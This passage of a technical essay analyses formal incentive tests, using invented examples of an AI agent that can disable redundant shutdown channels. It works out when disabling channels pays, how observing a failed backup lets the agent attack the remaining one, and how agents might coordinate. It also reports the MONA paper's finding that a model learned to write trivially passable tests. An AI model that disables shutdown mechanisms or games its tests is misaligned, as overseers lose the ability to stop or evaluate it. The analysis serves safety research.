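| C2 = 1 | S = 1 | D → C1, and separately S → U |

In the graph for C2 = 1, C1 no longer lies on a path to utility, so the path test finds no control incentive on it. That result is correct as long as C2 stays at 1, but it does not justify deleting the arrow from the ordinary graph, which has to cover both contexts.

With the "and" rule, the arrow from C1 to S would instead disappear when C2 = 0, and with the half-power rule it would remain in both contexts. The context in which the arrow disappears, if any, therefore gives information about the stop rule that the ordinary graph lacked.

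Using a separate graph for each context can sometimes rule out an incentive even when nobody knows which context holds. Suppose the agent can disable C1 only while a maintenance panel is open, and an interlock switches the backup on whenever the panel is open. Let M be 1 if the panel is open and 0 if it is closed, and let C2 = M. The ordinary graph still contains D → C1 → S → U, so it flags C1.

The agent can disable C1 only when the panel is open, and the stop depends on C1 only when the panel is closed. Neither context contains the whole path, so the agent stops every time and its action has exactly zero effect, however often the panel is open. This design needs the interlock to work, but unlike a backup with fixed reliability, it does not need the panel to be open with one particular probability.

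The method fails if the agent's decision determines the context. In the earlier variant where disabling C1 trips an alarm that activates C2, C2 is 1 if the agent disables C1 and 0 otherwise. A graph drawn for either value of C2 leaves out the action's effect on C2, so it cannot be used to compare the two actions.

Marking which variables are deterministic is also not enough. Boeken and colleagues mention D-separation, an extended blocking rule that uses such marks to find further independences. But when the backup always works, an "or" stop and an "and" stop would have the same marks, and C1 has an ICI only with the "and". To clear C1, the analyst needs the rule for S and the value of C2.

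### What the authors claim for the graphs

*Agent Incentives* describes the test's reliance on causal structure as both a strength and a weakness. An analyst can reach firm conclusions without knowing the quantitative relationships, but the test does not measure how strong an incentive is, so the analyst cannot use it to compare the strength of different incentives. The analyst must also know the causal relationships, although these often follow from design choices.

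They add that relationships that change are hard to express in causal diagrams. The link between C1 and the stop is one example, because it changes with the state of C2.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues make a similar concession in their essay about a related concept, the response incentive, which concerns the variables that an optimal decision must respond to. They write that graphical analysis can only distinguish an agent with an incentive to respond from one without, and they leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

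In their main application, Carey and colleagues write that a content recommender "may have" a control incentive on user opinion, which is as much as the path test can establish. They also note that an agent can still influence a variable when the graph rules out an ICI on it. An incentive to control a proxy for the variable can produce the same decisions as an incentive to control the variable itself, and the agent can also influence the variable as a side effect.

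### "Has" and "admits" in the MONA theorem

A theorem in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a result about possible models can turn into a claim about a particular agent. *MONA* proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent follows a plan of several steps that earns a high reward but that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the sum of present and future rewards. The proposed method trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

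Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for an action at step i, an ordinary agent "has" a control incentive on every state and reward from step i onward. A MONA agent has one on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval score, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof applies the path test from *Agent Incentives*, which Farquhar and colleagues restate correctly in terms of what a graph "admits". For the ordinary agent, they trace the path

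action i → state i → state i+1 → … → state j → reward j

for each later step j, and conclude that the graph admits an ICI on the states and rewards along it. The theorem's "has" is stronger than this conclusion.

In a two-step version of the shutdown example, the agent's first action can disable C1, whose condition is part of the first state. The second state records whether the agent is still running, and the second reward is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. A backup that always works stops the agent before the second step. The graph still has a path from the first action to the second reward, but the second state and reward are the same after either action, so neither has an ICI. This is true even though the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent of the kind the theorem describes.

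The negative half of the theorem needs no such correction. In the MONA graph, neither later rewards nor anything else downstream of the later states counts toward the utility of the present action. No path therefore runs from the action through later states or rewards to that utility, so the soundness proof rules out an ICI on those variables in every model with that graph. The safety argument for MONA depends on this half. An accurate restatement of the theorem would be that the ordinary graph allows incentives on later states and rewards, while no model with the MONA graph has them.

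Farquhar and colleagues' evidence that the incentive is real in some ordinary agents comes from their experiments. In one, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned high rewards but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. These results establish that a model could earn more reward by exploiting the tests in that environment, which the path alone could not show.

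Their informal explanation of a control incentive introduces a different confusion, because it is closer to value of control than to an ICI. They write that an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable directly. In the two-channel example, this definition would wrongly include C2 when the backup works and leave out C1 when the backup is dead.

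The conclusion that there is no incentive depends on there being no influence where the graph has no arrow. The overseer must judge an action by its expected usefulness, not by its observed outcome. Otherwise, later states would influence the approval score, and the graph would gain a path through them. In experiments where approval did depend on outcomes, Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking could occur despite the short-sighted training.

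Even without the arrows, a MONA agent could still carry out a multi-step hack. The first step might happen to earn a high immediate reward, in which case the agent could take it for that reason alone and exploit the result at the next step.

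## What is it worth to disable one, several or all of the channels?

In the two-channel example the agent could reach only one channel. When it can reach several, control of all of them together may be valuable even though control of any one alone is worthless. Suppose that three channels, C1, C2 and C3, always work unless someone disables them, that any one of them is enough to stop the agent, and that staying on is worth 10:

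S = 1 if C1 = 1, C2 = 1 or C3 = 1, and 0 otherwise;
U = 10(1 − S).

The example is again invented, and its numbers come from direct calculation.

### Joint value of control

Initially, the agent cannot disable any channel, so no arrow runs from its decision to a channel. It always stops, and its expected utility is 0. The joint value of control of a set of variables is the value of controlling them all together. Carey defines value of control in this general form, with one new function for each variable in the set. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* describes the simplest version as replacing a random variable with a decision variable. Controlling a set of channels therefore adds one decision per channel.

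| Channels the agent controls | Channels still working | Best attainable utility | Joint value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Control of one or two channels is worth nothing to an agent that could never control more than two, but control of the last channel is worth 10 to an agent that already controls the other two.

Adding a variable to the set cannot lower the joint value, because the agent can leave the new variable's behaviour unchanged. The textbook gives an example where the agent lacks this option. An agent uses smoke as a sign of fire when deciding whether to call for help. If it has to decide whether there will be smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, its expected utility falls from −22.6 to −23.2, because it can no longer infer anything about the fire from the smoke. This problem does not arise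 here, because the shutdown channels have no parents and the agent learns nothing from them.

An engineer who disabled the channels one at a time would see no effect from any of them. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) shows that such single-variable experiments, together with observational data, are enough to work out the effect of changing every variable at once if the outcome is a sum of separate, possibly nonlinear, contributions from the variables. The channels would meet this condition if each cut a third of the agent's power. Disabling one would then gain 10/3, and disabling all three would gain 10.

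Disabling any one channel alone has an effect of 0, but disabling all three has an effect of 10, so adding the individual effects gives the wrong joint effect. The engineer would get the same three zeros if the stop needed two working channels, or if it didn't depend on the channels at all. Testing every combination would identify the rule, but that takes 8 experiments for three channels and 1,024 for ten.

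### Complements and substitutes

Two variables, or two sets with no member in common, are complements if controlling both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less. Economists who study combined treatments use similar definitions. *When does IV identification not restrict outcomes?* (2024) defines two treatments as complementary for a person if receiving both changes the outcome by more than the sum of the two separate changes. *Multiple Treatments with Strategic Interaction* (2018) instead requires the average effect of one treatment to be larger when the other is present. Applied to one person and two yes-or-no treatments that never lower the outcome, the two conditions are algebraically the same.

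With more than two variables, whether two of them are complements or substitutes depends on what happens to the rest. If C3 keeps working, C1 and C2 are neither, because control of either or both is worth 0. If C3 is dead, control of either alone is still worth 0 but control of both is worth 10, so they are complements. An analyst who checked every pair with the third channel working would miss this complementarity. The analyst could find it by treating C1 and C2 as a single unit and comparing that unit with C3, since control of the unit is worth 0, control of C3 is worth 0, and control of all three is worth 10.

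### When the agent pays for each channel it disables

Now let the decision D choose any subset of the channels to disable, at a cost of c for each. If the agent disables k channels, its utility is

U = 10(1 − S) − ck.

The cost depends on the agent's action, not on the state of the channels, so the graph has a direct arrow from D to U as well as the three paths through C1, C2 and C3. If someone else disables a channel, the agent incurs no cost for it.

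| Channels the agent disables | Utility at c = 3 | Utility at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | −3 | −4 |
| Two | −6 | −8 |
| Three | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Disabling only one or two of the three channels has a cost but no benefit, so the agent should disable all of them or none. Disabling all three is better when 3c < 10, so the cost c per channel must be below 10/3. For example, the agent disables all three at c = 3, for a net gain of 1, and none at c = 4.

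To find the value of control, suppose the agent controls j channels for free. It can switch those off and then has to pay for the other 3 − j if it wants to stay on, or it can pay nothing and stop. The value of control is therefore

max(0, 10 − (3 − j)c) − max(0, 10 − 3c).

Shachter and Heckerman warn that the number of functions to search can grow exponentially. D has eight options here, so even one channel has 256 possible functions of D. This example doesn't require the search because a working channel never helps the agent, so keeping every channel it controls disabled is optimal.

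| Cost per channel | Control of one | Control of two | Control of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At c = 3 the agent would disable all three channels even without free control. Free control of one channel raises its utility from 1 to 10 − 6 = 4, control of two raises it to 7, and control of three to 10. The gains of 3, 6 and 9 are only costs saved. Each additional channel adds the same gain of 3, so at this cost the channels are neither complements nor substitutes.

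At c = 4, the agent nets 0 with no channels free. With one free, it pays 8 to disable the other two and nets 2. With two free, it pays 4 and nets 6, and with all three free, it nets the full 10. Control now changes what the agent does as well as what it pays. The channels are complements, since control of two together is worth 6, more than the 2 + 2 = 4 it would be worth separately.

The value of controlling a single channel rises with the cost of disabling until c = 10/3, then falls, reaching 0 at c = 5. When the cost is low, the agent needs little help. When it is high, help with one channel is not enough to make the other two worth disabling. At a cost of 10 or more, the agent gains nothing from being able to disable channels itself, so the values are the same as in the first table.

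### Which channels have an ICI?

D has eight options, so there are several alternative decisions d to consider when looking for an instrumental control incentive (ICI). Carey and colleagues require only one of them to make a difference under each optimal policy. For a set of variables, every variable in the set takes the value it would have under the same d.

At c = 3 the only optimal policy is to disable all three channels. Let the alternative decision d be "disable none". If C1 alone took the value it would have under d, it would work and stop the agent, which would still have given up utility to disable three channels. Utility would fall from 1 to −9, so C1 has an ICI, and by symmetry so do C2 and C3. If d were instead "disable only C1", C1 would stay disabled and utility would not change, but an ICI requires only one alternative that changes utility.

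If an engineer made C1 tamper-proof, the agent would lose 1, which is less than the drop of 10, because it could then leave everything alone and get 0. It would also lose 1 if all three channels were tamper-proof, while free control of C1 is worth 3.

At c = 4 the only optimal policy is to disable nothing, and no single channel has an ICI. Giving C1 the value it would take under any alternative decision d leaves C2 and C3 working, so the stop still occurs and utility stays at 0. No pair has an ICI either, because the remaining channel still works. But if all three channels took their values under "disable all", none would work and the agent would stay on. Its actual decision would still be "disable none", so nothing would be subtracted for disabling channels and its utility would be 10. The full set therefore has an ICI, and so does S, which would change from 1 to 0.

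The agent nevertheless leaves the channels alone. The full set would have an ICI whether the cost was 4 or 4,000, because the nested counterfactual changes the channels without including the cost of changing them. The ICI identifies a path through which the agent could affect its utility, but the cost follows a different path, directly from D to U. Predicting behavior from the ICI would therefore require adding that cost back in.

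An ICI on a set can therefore exist when no member has one. Each member can also have an ICI when the set has none. Suppose that disabling a single channel gains the agent 1 but triggers a fine of 1. The channel and the fine each have an ICI, because changing either alone would change utility. The set of the two has none, because the gain and the fine would cancel if both took their values under the same alternative.

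The graph does not show how many channels have to change together. A set passes the path test if at least one member is on a path, so {C1} passes, and so does every larger set containing C1.

### Stops that need m of n channels

Suppose now that the stop occurs if at least m of n channels work. The agent stays on only if at most m − 1 are left, so it has to disable at least

n − m + 1

of them. With five channels and a stop that needs three, for example, it must disable three. The original rule is the case m = 1, where the agent must disable all n. At the other extreme, m = n, every channel must work for the stop to occur, and disabling any one is enough.

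For three channels and an agent with no means of its own, the joint values of control are as follows.

| Working channels needed for a stop | Channels the agent must disable | Control of one | Control of two | Control of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When all three channels must work, they are substitutes. Control of C1 or C2 alone is worth 10, and control of both is also worth 10, because once one channel is off, disabling the other adds nothing.

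Under the middle rule, whether C1 and C2 are complements or substitutes depends on C3. While C3 works, they are complements, because disabling either one alone is worth nothing and disabling both is worth 10. Once C3 is disabled, they are substitutes, because disabling either one is enough to stop the outcome.

Substitutes also affect the ICI. Suppose D chooses which channels to disable, losing 4 units of utility for each, and the stop needs all three. The agent should disable exactly one, for a net gain of 6, and it does not matter which. Yet no single channel has an ICI. An ICI on C1 has to hold under every optimal policy, but under the optimal policy that disables C2, changing C1 makes no difference because disabling C2 already prevents the stop. The same argument applies to C2, C3 and every pair. Only S, U and the full set of three channels have an ICI.

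This gap is more worrying than the one at c = 4 under the original rule, because the agent is now certain to disable one channel even though no channel has an ICI. In the earlier case, no channel had an ICI either, but the agent did nothing. The new gap depends on an exact tie. If disabling C1 cost 3.9 and the others still cost 4, disabling C1 alone would be the only optimal policy, and C1 would have an ICI.

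When all channels cost the same to disable, the size of the smallest set with an ICI depends on whether disabling n − m + 1 of them is worth the cost. If it is, the agent leaves only m − 1 channels working, and a set has an ICI when it contains at least m channels. Any such set includes at least one disabled channel, and returning the whole set to its working state brings the stop back. If the cost deters the agent, a set has an ICI when it contains at least n − m + 1 channels, because turning them all off would prevent the stop.

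| Working channels needed, out of three | Smallest set with an ICI if the agent disables channels | Smallest set with an ICI if cost deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts assume that channels never fail on their own and share no component. If all three ran on one power supply, control of that supply alone would be worth 10.

### One decision for each channel

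So far, D has covered all the channels at once. An agent might instead make three decisions at different times, D1, D2 and D3, each of which leaves or disables the channel with the same number. This example again uses the rule that any one channel is enough, with a cost of 3 for each channel disabled.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend the single-decision analysis to such cases. One is to assume that every decision except the one of interest follows a fixed policy. The other is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, which sets the rule for every decision at once.

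If D2 and D3 are always "leave", D1 has no effect on the stop. Disabling C1 only lowers the agent's utility by 3, and neither C1 nor S has an ICI at D1. The same is true of D2 and D3 when the other two decisions are "leave". An analyst who checked each decision this way would find no incentive anywhere. If the whole policy is treated as one decision, the problem is the one already solved, in which the agent disables every channel, gains 1 on net, and has an ICI on each channel.

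Fixing the other decisions differently changes the first result.

| D2 and D3 | Utility if D1 is "leave" | Utility if D1 is "disable" | ICI on C1 at D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "leave" | 0 | −3 | No |
| One "disable" | −3 | −6 | No |
| Both "disable" | −6 | 1 | Yes |

Carey's thesis has a similar example, a lock with the combination 9, 9 and one decision for each digit. If the first decision is 9, the second has an ICI on the digit it sets, because only a 9 will open the lock. If the first is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second is, so the second has no ICI.

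Carey classifies incentives at a decision by the policies the other decisions might follow. An incentive is "A-optimal" if it is present under all optimal policies for the whole problem, and "E-optimal" if it is present under at least one. The "pre-optimal" versions make the same distinction across all policies, good or bad. The optimal versions are relevant to a fully trained system, while the pre-optimal versions also include systems that still make mistakes.

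At c = 3 the only optimal policy disables every channel, so D1 has an A-optimal ICI on C1. It is not A-pre-optimal, because it disappears when D2 or D3 is "leave". At c = 4 the only optimal policy leaves every channel alone, and no optimal version of the incentive is present. However, if D2 and D3 were both "disable" by mistake, leaving C1 alone would give −8 and disabling it would give −2. The 8 lost on the other channels is the same either way, and disabling C1 would lose a further 4 but gain 10. D1 therefore has an E-pre-optimal ICI on C1, even though an agent that planned all three decisions well would never reach that position.

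The path test can still rule out incentives. Carey shows that if a variable fails the test when the analyst treats all the other decisions as chance nodes, none of the four versions can be present. C1 passes because the path D1 → C1 → S → U exists regardless of the other decisions.

Complementary channels may also make the best policy hard to find by gradual improvement. If every decision starts as "leave" and c = 3, changing one decision lowers utility to −3 and changing two lowers it to −6. A training process that changed one decision at a time and kept only improvements would therefore never reach the optimal policy, though one that tried whole policies could.

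Everitt and colleagues point out that an analyst who treats the policy as one decision can no longer tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to. This matters little under the original rule, where the agent must disable all three channels to avoid a stop. It matters more when a stop requires every channel to work, because disabling any one of them would then be enough.

### Several agents

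Treating the whole policy as one decision works only if one agent makes all the decisions. Suppose three agents each control one channel, and each gains 10 if the system stays on but loses 3 by disabling its own channel. If all three disable their channels, each nets 7, but an agent that disables its channel alone gets −3.

This game has two stable outcomes in which no agent randomizes. If everyone leaves the channels alone, no agent gains by changing its choice, and the same is true if everyone disables. An agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If each of the other two will disable with probability p, independently, disabling is worth

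10p² − 3,

which is positive only if p is above about 0.55. With five agents and five channels the threshold is about 0.74, because four others have to act. In the stable outcome where everyone disables, each agent has an ICI on its own channel. In the other, none does.

If the stop required all three channels, the agents would have the opposite problem. Disabling any one channel would prevent the stop, so each agent would prefer that another paid to do it.

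The assumption of fixed policies is also harder to defend with several agents. Suppose the agent in charge of C1 gains free control of it and switches it off. If the other two agents still leave their channels on, that control is worth 0. But they may notice that C1 is off. Each then needs only one partner, and the probability it must assign to that partner's cooperation falls from about 0.55 to 0.3. If both respond by disabling their channels, control of C1 is worth 10 to the first agent. Everitt and colleagues object more generally that policies adapt, and that there is no reason to expect them to stay fixed under the hypothetical changes that define value of control and an ICI. They suggest using the single-decision test only where nothing else adapts to the change.

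They also give a machine learning example in which adaptation produces behavior that the test would miss. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, which learns to predict the real reward. The actor's score does not depend on how its action affects the world, so the actor has no ICI on the state of the world by the single-decision definition. But because the critic adapts to the rewards that follow, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state and earn more reward.

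### Dividing the joint value among the channels

One could summarize the example by giving each channel a share of the 10. The standard method in cooperative game theory is the Shapley value. Suppose the agent without means of its own acquires control of the channels one at a time. Each channel's contribution is the rise in joint value when the agent acquires it, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders.

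Three channels have six orders. Under the original rule, the first two channels in each order contribute 0 and the last contributes 10. C1 comes last in two of the six, so its Shapley value is

(2 × 10 + 4 × 0) / 6 = 10/3.

C1, C2 and C3 each get a share of 10/3, and the shares add up to 10. But disabling C1 never gains the agent 10/3. It gains 0 if C2 or C3 is working and 10 if neither is. An analyst who mistook the share for a gain would expect the agent to spend up to 10/3 on disabling C1 alone, which would gain it nothing.

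If each channel cut a third of the agent's power, every contribution would be 10/3 in any order, and the share would equal the actual gain. In the example with costs, the share also equals the value of controlling one channel when c is exactly 10/3, where the agent is indifferent between disabling all the channels and disabling none. At c = 4, the contributions are 2, 4 and 4, whatever the order of the channels. They still average 10/3, but controlling one channel alone is worth 2.

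The Shapley value is also the same under each stop rule. If the stop needs all three channels, the first channel disabled in each order contributes 10 and the others contribute nothing. If it needs two, the second contributes 10, and if it needs only one, the third does. Each channel comes first, second and third in equally many orders, so its share is always 10/3.

The interaction index distinguishes some of these cases. *On the Structure of Synergies in Cooperative Games* traces it to work by Guillermo Owen in 1972. The index for two of the three channels is their joint contribution minus their separate contributions, averaged over two conditions, with the third channel working and with it disabled.

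| Stop rule | Shapley value of each channel | Interaction, third channel working | Interaction, third channel disabled | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 10/3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Two are needed | 10/3 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| All three are needed | 10/3 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Each cuts a third of the power | 10/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive index means the channels are complements, and a negative index means they are substitutes. The two-channel rule has an index of 0 because opposite interactions average out, so the index alone does not distinguish it from a rule in which the channels do not interact.

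The game theorist Roger Myerson proposed an alternative, which compares a player's Shapley value in games with and without the other player. *On the Structure of Synergies in Cooperative Games* objects that in some games the Shapley value is higher only because fewer players share the total, and that Myerson's definition therefore classifies almost all pairs of members in the European Union and the International Monetary Fund as antagonistic. The same happens with the shutdown channels when a stop needs two of them. If C3 keeps working and the agent can't reach it, C1 and C2 each get 5 of the 10. If the agent can also disable C3, C1's share falls to 10/3, so C1 and C3 count as antagonistic, although their interaction index is 0.

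## What changes when the backup might fail?

In the examples so far, every working channel was certain to keep working unless someone disabled it, but real backups sometimes fail. This section modifies the two-channel example, in which the agent can disable C1 but cannot reach C2, so that C2 works with probability q, whatever the agent does. The agent must act without knowing whether C2 works. C1 still works for certain unless the agent disables it, and staying on is still worth 1. As before, the numbers are direct calculations for invented examples.

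If the agent leaves C1 alone, C1 stops it and its utility is 0. If it disables C1, it stays on whenever C2 fails, so its expected utility is 1 − q. The total effect of disabling C1 is therefore

(1 − q) − 0 = 1 − q.

For every q below 1, disabling C1 is the only optimal policy. The test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) keeps the decision at "disable" but gives C1 the value it would have under "leave". C1 then works, the stop occurs, and utility is 0 instead of the expected 1 − q. These two utilities differ unless q is 1, so C1 has an ICI at every lower value.

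| Probability that C2 works (q) | Total effect of disabling C1 | ICI on C1 | Value of control of C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 |

The ICI is present whenever q is below 1, but its size, 1 − q, shrinks gradually as q rises. Raising the backup's reliability from 0.5 to 0.999 makes the agent's gain 500 times smaller, but the ICI is still present. The value of control of C2 rises over the same range, because the agent gains more by removing a more reliable backup.

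Software for these diagrams also detects ICIs without measuring their size. In *PyCID*, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a Python library that can compute total effects and the value of an observation, but finds ICIs only from the graph. They list a numerical ICI as a likely extension once the library supports structural causal models.

### A cost of disabling

Now suppose that disabling C1 costs the agent c. Its expected utility is 1 − q − c if it disables C1 and 0 if it doesn't, so it disables C1 only if

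1 − q > c.

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, disabling C1 would give the agent an expected utility of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so it leaves C1 alone. C1 still has an ICI. If C1 took the value it would have under "disable" while the actual decision remained "leave", the agent would stay on with probability 0.05 and c would not be subtracted. Its expected utility would then be 0.05 instead of 0.

The value of control of C1 is also 0.05, since an agent that could switch C1 off at no cost would do so, and would then stay on one time in twenty. The next table keeps q at 0.95 and varies the cost. The loss is how much worse off the agent would be if an engineer made C1 tamper-proof.

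| Cost c | Agent's choice | Loss if C1 is tamper-proof | Value of control of C1 | ICI on C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disable | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.02 | Disable | 0.03 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.05 | Either | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.1 | Leave | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |

In every row, the loss and the value of control add up to 1 − q = 0.05, which is what an agent with no influence on C1 would gain from a free switch for it. The cost determines how much of this gain the agent can already obtain. When the cost is above the threshold, the agent can obtain none of it and would lose nothing if C1 were tamper-proof.

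An ICI therefore does not predict the action. *Agent Incentives* introduces the concept in terms of whether an agent would use its decision to control a variable. At q = 0.95 and c = 0.1 the agent would not, yet there is an ICI under the formal definition because, as in the example with three certain channels, the definition leaves out the loss from disabling C1. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a related distinction between an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and an ICI, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from control of the variable through the decision.

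An analyst needs both 1 − q and c to predict what the agent does, but the presence of an ICI shows only that q is not exactly 1.

### Checking the backup first

Suppose the agent can see whether C2 works before it decides. The graph gains an arrow from C2 to D, and a policy now assigns an action to each state of C2. With q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the best policy is as follows.

| State of C2 | Probability | Best action | Utility | ICI on C1 in this context |
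|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0.05 | Disable C1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Yes |
| Working | 0.95 | Leave C1 alone | 0 | No |

*Agent Incentives* defines an ICI relative to a decision context, which is a particular set of values that the agent observes. If the agent sees that C2 is dead, it disables C1. Giving C1 the value it would have under "leave" would then bring the stop back, and utility would fall from 0.9 to −0.1, because the penalty for disabling C1 would still apply. If the agent sees that C2 works, the state of C1 makes no difference to utility and there is no ICI.

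The earlier definition from Carey and colleagues requires a difference in only one possible context. Under that definition, there is still an ICI on C1 if the backup fails once in a million occasions, even though the agent sees on all the other occasions that disabling C1 would be pointless.

With the observation, the agent expects

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.045.

If the agent can't observe the backup, C2, the best it can do is leave C1 alone and get 0, so observing C2 is worth 0.045.

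In general, the value of the observation depends on what the agent would do without it. If the agent would leave C1 alone, the observation shows when disabling C1 is worthwhile, and its value is (1 − q)(1 − c). If the agent would disable C1, the observation saves it the cost c when C2 works, and its value is qc. At a cost of 0.1, the value changes with the backup's reliability as follows:

| q | Choice without looking | Value of observing C2 |
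|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disable | 0 |
| 0.5 | Disable | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | Either | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | Leave | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | Leave | 0.009 |
| 1 | Leave | 0 |

Redundancy can thus give an agent a new reason to learn about the shutdown system. An agent facing only C1 (q = 0) has nothing to find out. If there is also a backup that sometimes fails, it matters to the agent whether the backup has failed this time. Observing this is worth most at the reliability where the agent is undecided about disabling C1. It is worth nothing if disabling C1 carries no penalty, because the agent can then disable it every time without looking.

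Observing the backup's status also changes how often the stop fails. At q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, an agent that can't see the status never disables C1 and always stops. An agent that can see it disables C1 in exactly the 5% of cases where the backup is dead, and stays on in all of them. An operator who made the status visible to this agent would therefore make the stop less reliable.

*Agent Incentives* points out that designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the system shuts down when someone presses it. Here the agent has a response incentive on C2, and it responds by attacking C1 when C2 is down.

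Observing C2 is much less useful to the agent than controlling it. If the agent could switch C2 off without losing utility, it would disable C1 at a loss of 0.1 and stay on every time, for a utility of 0.9, twenty times the value of the observation. Observing C2 also leaves little to gain from controlling C1 without that loss. The agent already gets 0.045 of the possible 0.05, so the value of control of C1 falls from 0.05 to 0.005, which is the average utility the agent still loses by disabling C1.

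An imperfect inspection may be good enough. Suppose a test reports the true state of C2 with probability 0.9, whichever state that is. It reports "dead" with probability

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14,

and C2 really is dead in about 32% of those cases. Since 0.32 exceeds the cost of 0.1, the agent disables C1 after a "dead" report. It stays on with probability 0.045 and spends 0.014 on average, so the test is worth 0.031, about two thirds of the value of a perfect observation. Most of its attempts on C1 fail, because most reports of a dead backup are false alarms. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, as even after a "dead" report the backup would probably work and the agent would still leave C1 alone.

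### Three unreliable channels

Suppose the agent can now reach all three channels, C1, C2 and C3. Each channel it leaves alone works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and any one working channel stops it. If the agent disables none of them, it stays on only if all three fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each channel it disables makes staying on ten times as likely. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.05 for each channel it disables.

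| Channels disabled | Chance of staying on | Expected utility after costs | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 | – |
| One | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.041 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Three | 1 | 0.85 | +0.85 |

Disabling one channel and stopping there loses 0.041, but disabling all three gains 0.849. A one-step optimiser evaluates each disabling as if it were the last, so it leaves the channels alone. A planner that compares whole courses of action disables all three.

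Disabling the first, second and third channels raises the chance of staying on by 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9 respectively. Because these gains increase while the cost per channel, c, is constant, the best plan is to disable all the channels or none. The planner disables all three if the total cost, 3c, is below 0.999, which means c is below 0.333. The one-step optimiser starts only if c is below 0.009. When c is between 0.009 and 0.333, the planner disables all three channels and the one-step optimiser disables none.

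When the channels were certain to work, disabling the first or second of the three gained nothing. Now that they might fail, disabling the second is worthwhile at a cost of 0.05. If C1 is out for repair, the one-step optimiser will disable C2 for a net gain of 0.04 and then C3 for a net gain of 0.85. An evaluator who tested it only with all three channels in service would never see it interfere.

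Unreliable channels also change the result when a different decision governs each channel. When the channels always worked, the decision about C1 had an ICI on C1 only if the other two were out of action. Now there is always some chance that the other two fail, so the decision has an ICI on C1 whatever the policy at the other decisions. In Carey's classification, the incentive is now "A-pre-optimal", the strongest of the four kinds. That label covers both an effect of 0.009 when the other channels are left alone and an effect of 0.9 when they are disabled.

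The one-step optimiser in this example still counts the chance of staying on after each action. MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, gives an agent even less foresight. Suppose the agent acts on one channel per step and is either stopped or left on immediately after the third step. For the first two actions, staying on is a later reward, so MONA leaves it out of their utility. Unless the overseer approves of them, those actions only lower the agent's utility. At the third step, staying on is part of the immediate reward, so an agent that reaches that step with the other two channels no longer working still gains 0.85 by disabling the last one.

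### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have measured the same quantity since 1969, when Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure of how much each component matters to a system. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives three equivalent ways to calculate it when components fail independently:

- the rate at which the system's reliability changes with the component's reliability;
- the system's reliability when the component is known to work, minus its reliability when the component is known to have failed;
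- the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if this component works and fails if it does not.

The shutdown mechanism is what engineers call a parallel structure, because any one channel is enough to stop the agent. For two parallel components with reliabilities p₁ and p₂, Rausand derives an importance of 1 − p₂ for the first. With C2 as the second component, this is 1 − q, the total effect of disabling C1 in the two-channel example. A text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gives the formula for any number of parallel components, which amounts to the probability that all the others fail.

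For three channels with reliability 0.9, the importance of C1 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But disabling C1 raises the chance of staying on by only 0.009, because one time in ten C1 would have failed anyway. The gain is the importance multiplied by the channel's own reliability:

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

In the two-channel example C1 never failed on its own, so the importance and the gain were equal.

Disabling C2 raises the importance of C1 from 0.01 to 0.1, and disabling C3 as well raises it to 1. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019), which puts these definitions into a form that proof software can check, also compares pairs of components using a second derivative, which measures how the importance of one component changes with the reliability of the other. For C1 and C2 this derivative is −0.1, so removing all 0.9 of C2's reliability adds 0.09 to the importance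 of C1. A negative value means the two channels back each other up, which makes them complements for an agent trying to disable them.

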